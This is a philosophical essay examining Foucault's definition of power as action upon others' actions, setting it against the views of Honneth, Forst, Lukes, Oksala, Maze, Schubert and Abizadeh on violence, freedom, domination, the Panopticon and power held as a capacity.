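According to Menge, Honneth thought that a position of power can become stable in only three ways: the parties agree on norms, they reach a practical compromise, or one side keeps using force. Prisoners and schoolchildren have not agreed to their training or bargained over it, so Honneth concluded that constant force must hold the power over them in place.

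Menge answers with the example of a child learning to write. The teacher looks at how she holds the pen, how hard she presses and how she sits, and then decides what she should practise next. These judgements let the teacher say new things about the child, such as that her grip is poor for her age. After a while the child starts to correct herself. Desks in rows make this easier, because the teacher can see each pupil and separate those who chatter. Very little of this training involves moving anyone's body by force, and none of the three items on Honneth's list covers it.

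That seems right about handwriting. A teacher who closes a child's fingers around the pen is moving the child's body, but most lessons consist far more of instructions such as "try again," which don't involve physical force. A prisoner, by contrast, does his exercises behind a locked door, and guards will use force if he tries to leave. Some of what he does there may still be his own response to rewards and inspections, but he is physically confined all day. Honneth's charge is therefore more plausible for prisons than for primary schools.

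In 1982, Foucault said that power does not act directly and immediately on others, but his earlier wording conflicts with this. In *Bodies and power, revisited*, Butler quotes a passage from *Discipline and Punish* (1975) in which power relations have "an immediate hold" on the body and, among other things, train it, torture it and force it to carry out tasks. By the 1982 criterion, torture is violence, though people may use it in exercising power. The 1975 passage treats it simply as one of the things power relations do to bodies. Anyone who uses the 1982 essay to interpret the earlier book therefore has to correct the book's language in places.

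### Power as giving people reasons

Forst agrees with Foucault that a person under someone's power must have at least one other way of acting. He defines power much as Dahl did, as A's ability to change what B does, but he also includes what B thinks. In his account, A does this by changing the reasons that B recognizes. Forst calls such power "noumenal", meaning that it operates in people's thoughts. The reasons do not have to be good, and they may come from a sound argument, a lie, a tradition that nobody questions or a loaded gun.

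Forst's example of a tank shows why this idea is attractive. One person in the street welcomes the tank as a liberator, another fears it, and a third sees it as an enemy but is no longer afraid. Its gun is equally dangerous to all three, but the tank has no power over the third. You couldn't detect this change by counting tanks, or by counting soldiers if some of them had privately decided not to shoot. For the same reason, Forst thinks violent punishment is often a sign that power has failed.

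Forst's definition is narrower than Foucault's in one respect, because it requires A to intend the effect on B. He calls unintended effects "influence". If the supermarket had cut guaranteed hours purely to simplify its payroll, it would have influenced its staff without exercising power over them.

Some critics think reasons cannot explain as much as Forst wants them to. Susen, in *The Seductive Force of 'Noumenal Power'*, objects that Forst neglects the body and the unconscious. Forst (2018), in *Noumenal power revisited*, replies that bodily training also depends on ideas about what is normal or healthy, and that people can act on reasons without knowing where they got them. Emotions fit his account too, since a frightened person usually knows what she is afraid of. Steven Lukes, a leading theorist of power, asked what the theory excludes if it includes all of this. Forst answered that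 it excludes sheer violence, and that its main use is to distinguish the many ways of influencing people's minds.

*Is Power Noumenal in Nature* (2021) argues that the definition is inadequate and that its central claim is either trivial or false. The charge of triviality is hard to dismiss, because if every fear, habit and half-conscious assumption counts as recognizing a reason, saying that power works through reasons adds little to Foucault's claim that power works on people who act. *Power and normativity* (2024) accepts that the philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of action can clarify Forst's idea, but argues that the same theory leads to a different understanding of force and violence.

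The political theorist Clarissa Hayward raised a more concrete objection. For years the US Federal Housing Administration channelled investment towards neighbourhoods that only white people could live in. A white buyer who wanted a state-backed mortgage had to buy in such a neighbourhood, even if he rejected the racist beliefs behind the policy. Hayward concluded that the policy bypassed people's thinking. Forst answered that the buyer must still have had reasons for complying, such as a belief that nothing could change the rules or a concern for his children's schooling.

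Forst is right about the buyer's decision, but officials had already decided which houses a mortgage could pay for. The rules kept a Black family out of the same street, and that family lost an option whatever they thought of the reasons. Foucault says that people exercise power by structuring what others can do, which explains both families' situations more simply. Forst does say that A can "seal off" the space of reasons for B, but a family who cannot get a house may fully understand the reasons.

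### Narrow and wide definitions of violence

People can keep a family out of a neighbourhood without using physical force, and writers disagree about whether to call this violence. In her 2012 book on Foucault, Johanna Oksala defined violence as "intentional bodily harm". Maze lists three worries Oksala had about a broader definition. It would make violence harder to study. It would let governments dismiss protests and property damage as violent, and so ignore their political meaning. And if violence included things that no society can do without, such as language or exclusion, it would seem to be a permanent part of politics, which Oksala denied.

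Maze proposes instead that violence is whatever prevents people from acting otherwise. On this view, physical attacks are only the end point of violence, which also includes coercion, incentives and pressure to be normal. One example is the segregation of American cities, which economic and social arrangements sustain even though nobody now imposes it by force. Maze's definition picks up Foucault's phrase about closing the door on all possibilities but drops his requirement that violence act on a body or a thing. Oksala keeps that requirement but limits it to bodies, and adds that violence must do harm.

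| Case | Foucault's test | Oksala | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard beats a prisoner who wants to leave his cell | Violence | Violence | Violence |
| A guard carries a sleeping man outside without hurting him | Violence | Not violence | Violence |
| A demonstrator smashes the window of an empty shop | Violence against a thing | Not violence | Violence if it prevents someone from acting |
| A gunman gets a wallet without firing | Power | Not violence | Violence |
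| A manager stops staff from swapping shifts | Power | Not violence | Violence |

Oksala's definition of violence as bodily harm also has problems. Mayes (2014), in *Johanna Oksala, Foucault, Politics, and Violence*, a review of her book, complains that she adopts it without question. She says that the violence of modern states, which doctors and officials manage, is harder to detect than the violence of kings. But if violence is bodily harm, it should be equally visible in both cases. Mayes suggests she may mean that the reasoning behind modern violence is harder to detect, which is more plausible. He also notes that she treats violence as objectionable from the start, which makes it hard for her to say anything in favour of a riot.

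Maze answers Oksala's three worries. Researchers could still study assault or torture separately. Protesters would not lose legitimacy, because a wide definition of violence would also raise awkward questions about accepted forms of state violence. And if physical violence disappeared, it would still be worth asking who was preventing whom from doing what.

The first answer is fair, but the second has a serious drawback. Maze says that the American civil rights movement aimed to prevent segregation, and that such change involves violence as much as power. The same goes for sit-ins during the 2013 Gezi protests in Turkey. Maze accepts this and proposes to judge such acts by whether they widen or restrict freedom. That may be a good way to judge them, but the word "violence" then no longer distinguishes holding a sit-in from beating the people in it, as police officers did, and readers have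 to work out each time which kind is meant.

Maze's definition also makes it difficult to express Foucault's point about power. Under it, the manager's new contract would be violence because it removed two of the shelf-stacker's options, and so would almost any rule. Foucault already had a term for the extreme cases, "state of domination", which Maze takes to mean that violence has become very intense. "Domination" seems the better word for segregated housing, since it conveys how little chance some families had to live elsewhere without suggesting that anyone dragged them from their homes. A researcher will want the word "violence" for cases where someone did.

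## Why the person acted upon must be free

A guard can drag a man out of a room whatever the man decides, but ordering him out only makes sense if he could stay. Foucault made this a general condition of power: "Power is exercised only over free subjects, and only insofar as they are free." That sounds backwards, since gaining power over people usually seems to mean reducing their freedom.

### The argument

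Foucault used "free subjects" to mean individuals or groups who can actually behave in several ways. They do not need legal rights, good options or minds that nobody has influenced. A union deciding whether to strike is a free subject, and so is a man deciding whether to hand over his wallet at gunpoint.

The person acted upon must be free because Foucault defines power as acting on other people's actions. If outside causes already determine everything a person will do, there is nothing left for anyone to encourage, discourage or forbid. Foucault wrote that there is no relationship of power where "the determining factors saturate the whole". He added that without any possibility of refusal, power would amount to physical determination.

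Foucault called freedom both a precondition of power and its permanent support. When a nurse tries to persuade a patient to take a sedative, for example, she exercises power over him only if he can refuse before she starts and for as long as she continues. If an injury left him unable to refuse anything, her power over him would end rather than become complete, and she would only be caring for his body.

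Power can still reduce people's freedom. The manager's new contract took two options away from the shelf-stacker and gave them much more to lose by refusing overtime. Patton (1989), in *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom*, distinguishes the actions that an exercise of power removes from those that must remain for it to count as power. Foucault's condition concerns the actions that remain, so anyone who accepts it can still object to the loss of the others.

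The condition is also very easy to meet. In the January 1984 interview, which Freyenhagen quotes, Foucault said that even someone who seems to have "all power" over another person has power only because the other could still commit suicide, jump out of the window or kill the person in control. A hostage who could throw himself off a roof is therefore a free subject. Being free in this sense means that his captor still has to reckon with him, but it implies almost nothing about how bad his situation is.

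### Lasting provocation

Foucault thought that people's ability to refuse keeps power relations in motion. He called this "agonism", a word he coined from the Greek for "combat". His English translator compares it to a wrestling match in which opponents taunt each other and react to each other's moves.

The 1982 translation makes the idea harder to follow, because it contrasts agonism with "an essential freedom". Schubert (2020) writes in *Freedom as Critique. Foucault Beyond Anarchism* that the French has "antagonism" where the English has "freedom". Foucault was comparing two kinds of conflict. In a head-on confrontation, the two sides block each other from moving, whereas in agonism each side's move gives the other a reason to make a new one.

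If a head teacher bans phones, pupils might hide them in their pencil cases. If she then requires transparent pencil cases, they might send messages from their watches, so she bans watches too. Someone who read only the school rules would not understand why pencil cases had to be transparent. For this reason, Foucault recommended that researchers start from resistance, which he compared to a chemical catalyst that brings power relations to light. To find out what a society means by sanity, for example, he suggested that they look at what is happening in the field of insanity.

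The English version also leaves out a sentence that Schubert translates, where Foucault claims that freedom must resist an exercise of power that ultimately aims to determine it completely. This seems exaggerated. The head teacher wants pupils to put their phones away, but she isn't trying to control everything they do. By Foucault's own argument, if she gained total control, she would no longer be exercising power over them.

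### Open struggle and total victory

Foucault ended the essay by asking what happens when such provocation goes further. He noted that people use the word "strategy" for choosing means to an end, acting on a guess about what others will do, and depriving an opponent of the ability to fight. All three occur together in war, but not in most power relations. The head teacher, for example, plans ahead and tries to guess what her pupils will do, but does not want to leave them helpless.

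Foucault wrote that those in charge eventually reach the limits of power when they tighten their control to make the disobedient submit. They may reduce the other side to "total impotence", in which case victory replaces the exercise of power. Or they may turn the people they govern into adversaries, and can then only react to what those people do.

Suppose a bus company punishes lateness more and more harshly until all its drivers walk out. The managers can no longer tell anyone which route to drive, and spend their days responding to pickets. If they sack every driver, they win, but they have no power over how anyone drives a bus until they hire new staff.

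In most struggles, each side would prefer a stable arrangement that lets it direct the other's conduct fairly reliably. The company might want a no-strike agreement, and the union a say in the disciplinary code. Foucault called such a settlement both the fulfilment of the struggle and its suspension, because the winners get what they fought for but the losers may start the struggle again.

Historians can therefore describe the same events either as a struggle or as a power relationship. Foucault mentioned political structures that stem from an invasion. A peasant who pays rent to a descendant of the invaders follows the rules of land tenure and is also on the losing side of an old war. Foucault thought that comparing the two descriptions makes domination visible. A historian would need the rent book to see how the lord collects his rent every autumn, and a history of the battles to see that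 people once contested his position.

### Whether slaves are subject to power

Foucault used slavery to illustrate this requirement of freedom, writing that it "is not a power relationship when man is in chains". One objection from sociology is that any theory with this result must be wrong, because slave owners had about as much power over other people as anyone has ever had.

This objection leaves out the words "when man is in chains". The revised translation adds that slavery is a relationship of power when the slave can move about and has at least some chance of escape. Chains keep a man in place but do not make him work, so owners threatened to whip people or sell their children, and handed out small privileges. These methods acted on what enslaved people might do, so Foucault's definition covers much of what slave owners did from day to day.

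Foucault's sentence about chains is still too broad. A galley slave chained to his bench could refuse to row, so the overseer threatens him with a whip to make him row. Foucault's phrase "only insofar as they are free" allows for this case, and is more accurate than the sentence about chains.

Foucault's later idea of a state of domination explains how slavery differs from teaching or nursing. His main example in the 1984 interview was marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could be unfaithful to her husband, get money out of him or refuse him sex, but Foucault said these were only tricks that never reversed the situation. Enslaved people could likewise work slowly, break tools or run away, but most remained enslaved.

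Freyenhagen presumes that the slave in chains is also in a state of domination, and on his scale the most extreme domination leaves no freedom at all. This is hard to reconcile with Foucault, who described domination as a frozen relation of power and held that a relation without any freedom is not one of power. It seems simpler to call the chain a physical constraint and keep "domination" for the slave's dealings with his owner, though many enslaved people lived under both.

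### Shaping what people want

In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault quoted the eighteenth-century penal reformer Joseph Servan, who wrote that a stupid despot may use iron chains, but a true politician binds people more strongly "by the chain of their own ideas". Foucault objected only that Servan neglected the body, whose habits also matter. Someone bound in this way could act otherwise but does not want to. This raises a harder question for Foucault than slavery does, which is whether a woman is free when she acts on wants that other people have formed.

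In *Power* (2005; first edition 1974), Lukes argues that earlier researchers had looked for power in too few kinds of situations. Dahl studied who wins when people openly disagree. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz also studied how people keep complaints from reaching a decision. Lukes added cases in which people have no complaint because someone has shaped their perceptions and wants. He suggested that "the supreme exercise of power" is getting others to have the desires you want them to have.

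Suppose dust from a quarry settles on a nearby town. Residents who want the dust controlled may lose a council vote, or the quarry's owners may have friends on the council who prevent a vote. Or the residents may have grown up thinking that laundry grey with dust is part of life, partly because the local paper, which the owners also run, has always treated it that way. Then nobody objects, so the owners have no opposition to defeat.

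These residents meet Foucault's condition, since they could complain, but they don't want to, partly because of what the owners did. A person can therefore be a free subject in Foucault's sense and still want what someone more powerful needs her to want.

Lukes's claim is difficult to establish in a particular case. He says that such people have real interests they may not know about, and a critic could reply that the researcher is substituting his own preferences for theirs. Lukes holds that evidence can support or refute claims about real interests. He also reproduces the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons subordinate people comply. They may be unaware of their interests, but they may also be resisting in secret, getting something in return, or judging that they would lose too much by resisting openly. The residents, for example, may keep quiet because they need jobs at the quarry.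 A researcher could check this by asking people who have retired or moved away.

In the 1970s, Foucault claimed that power produces people as well as holding them back. For example, people threw off old sexual prohibitions and then faced a new demand to be slim, good-looking and tanned. Lukes thinks the general claim, taken literally, made no sense. Foucault described prisons and similar institutions as their designers intended them, without examining how far they succeeded in changing anyone. In his last years, he said instead that people actively form themselves, using patterns that their culture proposes, suggests or imposes on them. Lukes argues that Foucault's view then lost its radicalism and became what sociologists had long taught, that people grow up into roles, adopt them as their own and may feel they chose them.

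Lukes is persuasive about prisons, since a building's plan does not show what happened to the people inside. His charge that the late Foucault was only restating ordinary sociology is weaker. As Lukes himself says, Foucault added that these practices could be different, and that employers, doctors and teachers use them to govern people. Calling the process "socialization" also does little to explain how it works. Lukes cites the philosopher Sandra Bartky, who compared a woman who checks her make-up half a dozen times a day to a prisoner who polices himself because a guard may be watching. Her comparison describes a specific mechanism, and a researcher can ask who benefits from it and what happens to women who stop.

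Shaping people's wants does not always reduce their options. Susan Bordo, another writer whom Lukes discusses, described a woman who takes up weight training to get a fashionable body and finds that her new muscles give her the confidence to assert herself at work.

Lukes makes a similar point about Clarissa Hayward's study of two schools in Connecticut. Teachers at the school in a poor, largely black neighbourhood stressed obedience, while pupils at the school in a wealthy white suburb helped make the rules and sometimes argued with their teachers. Hayward concluded that unspoken norms limited the suburban children just as firmly. Lukes answers that norms can liberate people as well as constrain them, and that Hayward overlooks the many freedoms these children had. If he is right, it matters what kind of wants a school gives its pupils.

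### Whether there is anyone to liberate

If power forms people's wants, it is unclear whom liberation would set free. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor criticized Foucault's treatment of liberation in a 1984 article, to which Patton replies. Taylor held that power always imposes on someone by frustrating important desires or purposes the person already has. In Patton's illustration, stopping a woman from visiting her family would count as such an imposition, but depriving her of her favourite soap powder would not. Taylor argued that removing such an imposition is liberation, so the idea of power makes no sense without the idea of liberation. Because Foucault wanted to keep the idea of power but discredit the idea of liberation, Taylor called Foucault's concept of power incoherent.

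Patton answers that Foucault's concept of power requires only a being that can respond to a situation in one way rather than another, not a person with ready-made purposes. Patton calls this a "very thin conception" of the subject. A father who gives his small son a taste for tidiness exercises power over him in Foucault's sense, even though he frustrates no desire the boy already had.

Patton also distinguishes external obstacles from limits within a person, such as fears, habits and ideas of what is normal. The categories available in a society set some of these inner limits. Patton cites the philosopher Ian Hacking, who claimed that multiple personality was invented around 1875. Before then, people may have been deeply divided in themselves, but nobody could understand their life through that category. On Patton's reading of Foucault, a man who rejects his society's idea of masculinity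 today is becoming a different kind of person, with more ways of living open to him. He need not be releasing an existing true self.

This clears Foucault of incoherence and makes his dispute with Taylor look smaller. Taylor is right that any particular exercise of power could stop. If the company restored the thirty guaranteed hours, the shelf-stacker would be free of the new contract, and she could reasonably call that a liberation. Foucault could agree, since he denied only that a society could exist without any power relations.

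A drawback of this thin conception of the subject, however, is that a being able to respond in more than one way may have no idea why it prefers one response.

### Being able to question one's own wants

Schubert argues that the 1982 essay answers critics of *Discipline and Punish*, who had complained that power seemed to determine people so completely that they could never resist. By the essay's definition, people under power can always act otherwise. Schubert thinks many readers have mistaken this for a solution to another problem about freedom, which the essay does not solve, of how people could get any distance from wants that power has formed.

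Suppose an employee's firm lets him choose his hours, asks for his ideas and praises him for challenging wasteful procedures. He works until ten most nights because he wants to succeed. He is a free subject because he could go home. Schubert says that neoliberal government, which encourages people to be creative and responsible for themselves, works through this kind of freedom and even welcomes some resistance. But the employee could be free to go home and still be unable to ask where his idea of success came from.

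Schubert calls the ability to ask such questions "freedom as critique". People have to learn and practise it, so it cannot follow from a definition of power. He thinks Foucault obscured this by equating the claim that people under power could always resist with the claim that some resistance is always going on.

Schubert explains what is missing with an idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit and others. A benevolent dictator may leave his subjects alone, but they lose their freedom if he changes his mind. The rule of law can protect them under bad rulers as well as good ones. Similarly, the employee may read a novel that makes him rethink his ambitions, but only by luck. Schubert wants institutions that make such reflection likely, for instance through an education policy that addresses how sexist and racist norms shape people. He therefore disagrees with readers of Foucault who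 regard institutions simply as limits on freedom.

Schubert accepts that such an education would also form pupils' wants, perhaps including a wish to seem critical. He thinks nobody gets entirely outside the influences that formed them, so critical reflection must keep checking itself. He also allows that someone may examine a norm and decide that it is fine. Learning a want from other people, as everybody does with many of their wants, therefore does not make someone unfree. It is more useful to ask whether the person could examine the want and give it up. For the monk who approves of every rule after ten years, it would matter whether he can read critics of monastic life, talk to monks who have left, and leave without ruining himself.

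The first half of the 1982 essay discusses how subjects are formed. Foucault described struggles against a form of power that ties people to an identity, and he suggested that the aim today may be "to refuse what we are". He presented this refusal as a task but didn't explain how people formed by power become able to refuse. Schubert wants institutions to help people develop that ability.

### Telling harmful power from harmless

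Teachers, abbots and employers all exercise power over free subjects, so the freedom condition gives no basis for deciding which of them to resist. Fraser (1981) argued in *Foucault on Modern Power* that Foucault was confused about how to judge power. In his historical work he set aside the usual liberal question of whether power is legitimate, and she thought this had helped him see how power operates in everyday practices. But she could not tell how much he was rejecting. If he was rejecting only liberal standards, he seemed to need others, and she found none readily apparent. If he was rejecting all standards, it was hard to see how his writing could be so clearly politically engaged. At times he even seemed to rely on liberal standards himself.

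Fraser wrote this before the 1982 essay and the 1984 interview, and Freyenhagen's reply draws heavily on Foucault's later statements. In the interview, Foucault said the problem was to find the laws, management techniques and personal ethics that would let people play games of power "with a minimum of domination". Freyenhagen takes this as an open statement of Foucault's values, or at least of what he was against. He argues that people can oppose an evil without having a positive ideal, much as a doctor can treat pain without a theory of perfect health.

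Freyenhagen makes this aim more specific by separating states of domination from what Foucault called "effects of domination". In a state of domination, the weaker party's beliefs hardly matter. Effects of domination arise when people accept a relationship as more fixed than it is, and so help to fix it. If all the shelf-stackers believe nobody could ever change the rota, none of them will call the union, and the rota will stay as it is. Freyenhagen thinks Foucault's kind of history is most useful here, because it can make people notice forms of power they had taken for granted. It is less needed in a case like keeping a slave in chains, where the wrong is already obvious.

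Keeping domination to a minimum still allows its use in some cases. Freyenhagen gives the example of temporarily restraining someone to prevent a rape, which he counts as domination but the lesser evil. Foucault considered even milder forms of power dangerous because they can harden into domination.

Not everyone thinks Foucault's distinction between power and domination can support these claims. Schubert reports that the philosopher Martin Saar sees it mainly as a concession to persistent interviewers. The end of the 1982 essay counts against this view, because Foucault discussed domination there without being asked. But those pages explain how domination arises and don't say that people should minimize it, so Freyenhagen does have to rely on the interviews for that claim.

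Freyenhagen offers no proof that domination is bad. He thinks critics who demand a foundation for Foucault's values are assuming a disputed view of what philosophy has to do. His reply is reasonable for slavery, because few people need convincing that it is bad, but it helps less with the case of a two-year-old girl, who has little room to act otherwise and cannot swap roles with her mother. Freyenhagen says Foucault need not have seen anything wrong with parenting, but his scale alone does not explain why, since it would place the girl close to domination.

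Lukes's definition handles this case better. He counts power as domination when it works against people's interests by preventing them from living "as their own nature and judgment dictate". A mother who keeps her daughter away from a hot stove does not prevent her from living that way. But Lukes must then say what someone's own judgment is, and other people may have formed it.

He also mentions the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's idea of power that increases another person's abilities, as mothering, teaching and therapy can. This suggests checking whether the weaker party gains more room to act otherwise over time, which we can do without deciding what her real interests are. A mother decides what her daughter eats at two. If she still decides it when her daughter is thirty, she may be dominating her, even if the daughter says she likes it that way.

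## Whether power can be held as a capacity

Foucault wrote in 1982 that power exists only when someone puts it into action, so he could not easily agree that a person can have power without using it. Most people would say that a mother who has let her daughter choose her own supper all month has had power over the girl the whole time, because she could still overrule her tomorrow.

Readers often conflate this remark with three other claims Foucault made about the nature of power. The four claims are logically separate, and some are more defensible than others.

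### Four separate claims

Foucault made all four in "Method", a chapter of the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, and returned to them in "The Subject and Power".

| Claim | 1976 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Power is not a substance | It is "the name that one attributes to a complex strategical situation" | "power as such does not exist" |
| Nobody owns power | It "is not something that is acquired, seized, or shared" | The word "designates relationships between partners" |
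| Power exists only when someone exercises it | "it is produced from one moment to the next" | "Power exists only when it is put into action" |
| Patterns of power have aims but no single author | Power relations are "both intentional and nonsubjective" | There are "objectives pursued by those who act upon the actions of others" |

Foucault called power relations "intentional and nonsubjective", meaning that people who exercise power have aims, sometimes shamelessly open ones, but nobody need have designed the larger pattern their actions form. He warned readers not to look for a "headquarters" directing it. A father, for instance, does not represent the state within his family, though campaigns to raise or lower the birth rate relied on families, as did doctors who treated sexuality as a medical matter.

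In 1982 Foucault put more weight on persons, writing that talk of structures or mechanisms of power makes sense only if we suppose that "certain persons exercise power over others". Even a pattern of power that no one designed therefore requires people who exercise power.

A debt is not a substance, since it consists only in what one party owes another. Yet a bank can own a debt and sell it, and the debt still exists when nobody is trying to collect it. So someone who agrees that power is not a substance can still think that people have power and keep it while doing nothing. Whether anyone planned a pattern is a separate question. In a traffic jam, for example, every driver is trying to get somewhere, but none of them planned the jam.

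The claim that power is not a substance is the safest of the four, and Foucault's critics can easily accept it. Lukes, for example, thinks that people have power, but he regards it as an ability, which, like a debt, is not a substance. Foucault and his critics disagree about whether people can hold such an ability over others, and whether it exists when they are not using it.

### Abilities that nobody is using

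Lukes thinks power is a capacity, "a potentiality that may never be actualized", just as a pianist who is asleep still has the ability to play. The political philosopher Peter Morriss called the mistake of equating an ability with its use the "exercise fallacy". Lukes cites the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who found this mistake in David Hume's view that the distinction between a power and its exercise is frivolous. It is also a mistake to equate power with the resources behind it. Lukes points out that the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq, but that this did not amount to having power.

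Foucault can be accused of the exercise fallacy. He had a word, "capacity", for abilities over things, but no word for an ability over people that someone is not using. The supermarket manager was able to cut guaranteed hours before he cut anyone's, and a person thinking of taking a job there would have wanted to know that. The political theorist Brian Barry remarked that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. The CIA would pay an official for what he is able to do, whether or not he is doing it now.

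Foucault had reason to be suspicious of abilities, because they often explain very little. Lukes quotes Bruno Latour, who called power a "pliable and empty term" and wanted to abandon it. In a play by Molière, a doctor says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". Saying that the shelf-stacker works on Saturdays because the manager has power over her explains no more than that. A researcher who asked Foucault's question, "What happens?", would look at the contract and how the manager hands out hours.

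This is a good argument for studying how people exercise power, but it doesn't show that unused power does not exist. Opium has the capacity to send people to sleep even before anyone takes it, and a driver should know that before taking any.

Foucault's own account also depends on abilities that people are not using. A person's field of possible action includes the likely result of each thing she could do. If the shelf-stacker refuses, one likely result is that the manager will give her fewer hours. The fact that he can and would do this affects her decision even if she never refuses and he never cuts her hours. We could not describe her field of possible action without including what people could do but are not doing.

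Dyrberg (2014), in *Foucault on the Politics of Parrhesia*, argues that Foucault moved from seeing power as something that produces submission towards seeing it as being able to act. The 1984 interview gives this some support, since a state of domination depends on what the weaker party could do, and it can continue while the stronger party does nothing. But Foucault did not withdraw the 1982 sentence.

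Foucault may not have needed to claim that power exists only when it is exercised. Lukes had himself concentrated on the exercise of power in the first edition of his book and later admitted that this was a flaw. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, agrees, and argues that the admission undermines Lukes's case unless Lukes accepts that he was not using a concept of power at all. Foucault could make a similar concession with less damage to his account. "Action upon action" is a good definition of *exercising* power, which is what he said he was asking about, and it doesn't depend on the claim that power does not exist at other times.

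### The Panopticon

The most awkward case for Foucault is the Panopticon, a type of prison he discusses in his own work. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed it in the late eighteenth century, with a ring of cells around a central tower. Light enters each cell from behind, so someone in the tower can see the prisoner, but blinds stop the prisoner from seeing whether anyone is there. Prisoners who know a guard may be watching at any moment will behave as if he always is.

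In *Discipline and Punish* Foucault concluded that "the perfection of power should tend to render its actual exercise unnecessary". In 1982 he wrote that power exists only when someone exercises it. Together these claims have the odd result that a perfect Panopticon with an empty tower might contain no power.

One solution is to count the tower as an ongoing action, because somebody built it to affect what prisoners would do, and Foucault's definition includes acting on actions that may arise in the future. Menge also holds that built structures can help constitute power, as a wall does when it saves people from arguing about a boundary every day.

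But the builder acted long ago. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, the political theorist Abizadeh (2025) discusses a mafia boss whose men obey him because of a reputation he earned years before. Abizadeh says that the boss exercised power when he built the reputation, but that he does not exercise power today by benefiting from it. The same seems true of the tower's builder. If he has died, it would be strange to say that he is now exercising power over prisoners born since.

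A more promising candidate is someone who stands ready to act. Abizadeh describes a farmer who owns a rainmaking machine and plans to use it only if the day stays dry. It rains, so she leaves the machine idle. In his view she has still exercised her power to ensure rain, because leaving it idle was part of her plan. A guard in a prison tower who would punish any prisoner he saw misbehaving is in a similar position on a day when everyone behaves. If the tower is empty, a director who makes surprise inspections might be in that position instead.

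This covers most real prisons, but only by extending the word "exercise" to include being able and willing to act, which is very close to what Morriss and Lukes mean by having a capacity.

Foucault's own answer was that the prisoner "simultaneously plays both roles" by watching himself as a guard would. On this view, somebody is still acting when the tower is empty. This answer explains well how the effect lasts, but not why the prisoner controls himself in the way the director wants. To explain that, we have to mention what the director could do to him.

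In another of Abizadeh's examples, the mafia boss does not even have a plan. His men learn that a police officer is building a case against him, and they kill the officer without telling the boss. He does not know about the case, so he neither acts nor deliberately holds back. Abizadeh calls this "elicitory" power because the boss gets what he wants without doing anything to bring it about.

Barry and another political theorist, Keith Dowding, would resist calling such cases power. They distinguish people who exercise power from those who merely benefit from what others do. Dowding calls this kind of benefit "systematic luck". Abizadeh answers that the boss's men would have acted differently if he had wanted something else. A farmer without a machine may be just as pleased when it rains, but she is only lucky, because the weather does not change with her wishes.

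He is persuasive about the boss, but his other main example, the owner of a giant corporation, is less clear. A government keeps corporate taxes low because it expects the owner to move the company abroad if taxes rise. The owner need not have threatened anyone or moved a company before, so we cannot trace his position back to an earlier exercise of power. But the government is responding to what almost any profit-seeking owner would do. If this owner privately came to favour higher taxes, the government might still keep them low, against his wishes.

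So the claim that power exists only when someone exercises it is false if it means that people have no power over others between one action and the next. A weaker version is still plausible, in which power over people often needs occasional use to keep it going, as a pianist's skill needs practice. Prisoners who never see anyone punished may eventually test whether anyone is watching, and if nothing happens, the tower will no longer control them. Foucault wrote that perfect power "should tend" to make its exercise unnecessary, and a prison might get close to that point without reaching it.

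### Power that depends on other people

Suppose a judge sentences a man to two years in prison. She herself only speaks and signs a form. A clerk records the sentence, two officers drive the man to prison, and guards lock him in. If they all ignored her, her words would have no more effect than a spectator's.

The philosopher Thomas Wartenberg called this kind of support "social alignment". One person has power over another partly because third parties, whom he called "peripheral agents", coordinate their behaviour in a way that gives the first person control over something the second needs or fears. The clerk and the guards need not approve of the sentence. A guard may think it too harsh but lock the door anyway to keep his job. Without such backing, the judge would be more like a robber, who has to hope that nobody steps in.

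The judge's power therefore depends on other people, unlike a pianist's skill, which the pianist would still have on a desert island. If the judge retires, she knows as much law as before, but the power to imprison people passes to her successor. While she is in office, she still has a capacity, even when she isn't using it. On the Sunday before a trial, she is able to imprison a man that week, and her neighbour is not.

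This middle position preserves much of what Foucault meant when he denied that anyone owns power. Power is not an object that someone can put away or take along to a new job. He made a similar point about the Panopticon, where almost anyone can operate the tower, including the director's friends or servants. But people also "have" things that are not objects, such as a good reputation or a seat in parliament. The claim that nobody owns power is therefore defensible if it means that nobody holds power independently of what others do, but not if it means that we can never truthfully say who has power over whom.

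Foucault might still worry that such statements make power look fixed, when any list of who has power describes a changing relationship at one moment. That is a reason to date the list and update it later. A defendant would still want to see a list of judges, for example, even though it goes out of date as soon as one of them retires.

*The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) includes this dependence on others in its definition of social power. An agent has social power within a given social structure if they can bring about certain outcomes with help from some people and against opposition from others.

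In the courtroom, *c* is the legal system, *v* is the judge, and *O* is that the man spends two years in prison. *X*, the people who help, includes the clerk and the guards. *Y*, the people who resist, includes the man himself and perhaps a brother who tries to hide him. Either group may be empty.

Abizadeh disputes the assumption, which he traces to Weber, that social power is always power to overcome resistance. He thinks this assumption has led many writers to reduce social power to power-over. People can also get things done with others' assistance, as Arendt emphasized. They may act jointly on a shared intention, but Abizadeh also includes looser kinds of coordination, some of which are not strategic. He notes that Hobbes expressed both views at different times. Eleven years before the definition in *Leviathan*, Hobbes had defined power as the excess of one person's power over another's.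 Abizadeh places Foucault in the power-over tradition, though with a conception less centred on agents.

Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this definition makes all of an agent's power social. If both groups can be empty, a hermit who can lift a stone seems to have social power over where the stone lies. Kolodny proposes instead that social power is the capacity to effect an outcome with the assistance of *X*, "thereby affecting patients *Y*". Patients here are the people affected.

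Abizadeh's 2025 article contains a possible answer. Even lifting a boulder usually depends on other people, because they could claim it as theirs and stop you. This answer applies to most boulders, but not to the hermit if nobody is near enough to object.

Kolodny's version also works better when no one resists. Suppose the convicted man is homeless and glad to spend two winters indoors. The judge has still decided where he will live, and it seems odd to describe her power by resistance he never considered offering. Kolodny drops resistance from the definition, so the man counts simply as someone her decision affects. Foucault's definition has the same advantage, since the judge has changed what the man can do whether or not he minds.

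However, neither definition separates power from violence. A guard who carries a sleeping man outside while a colleague holds the door affects the man and has help doing so, but by Foucault's test this is violence. The two approaches fit together quite well if we make the outcome more specific. A person has power over others, in a sense close to Foucault's, if she is able, usually with help, to change what they can do or what they would lose by doing it. She exercises that power when she makes such a change.

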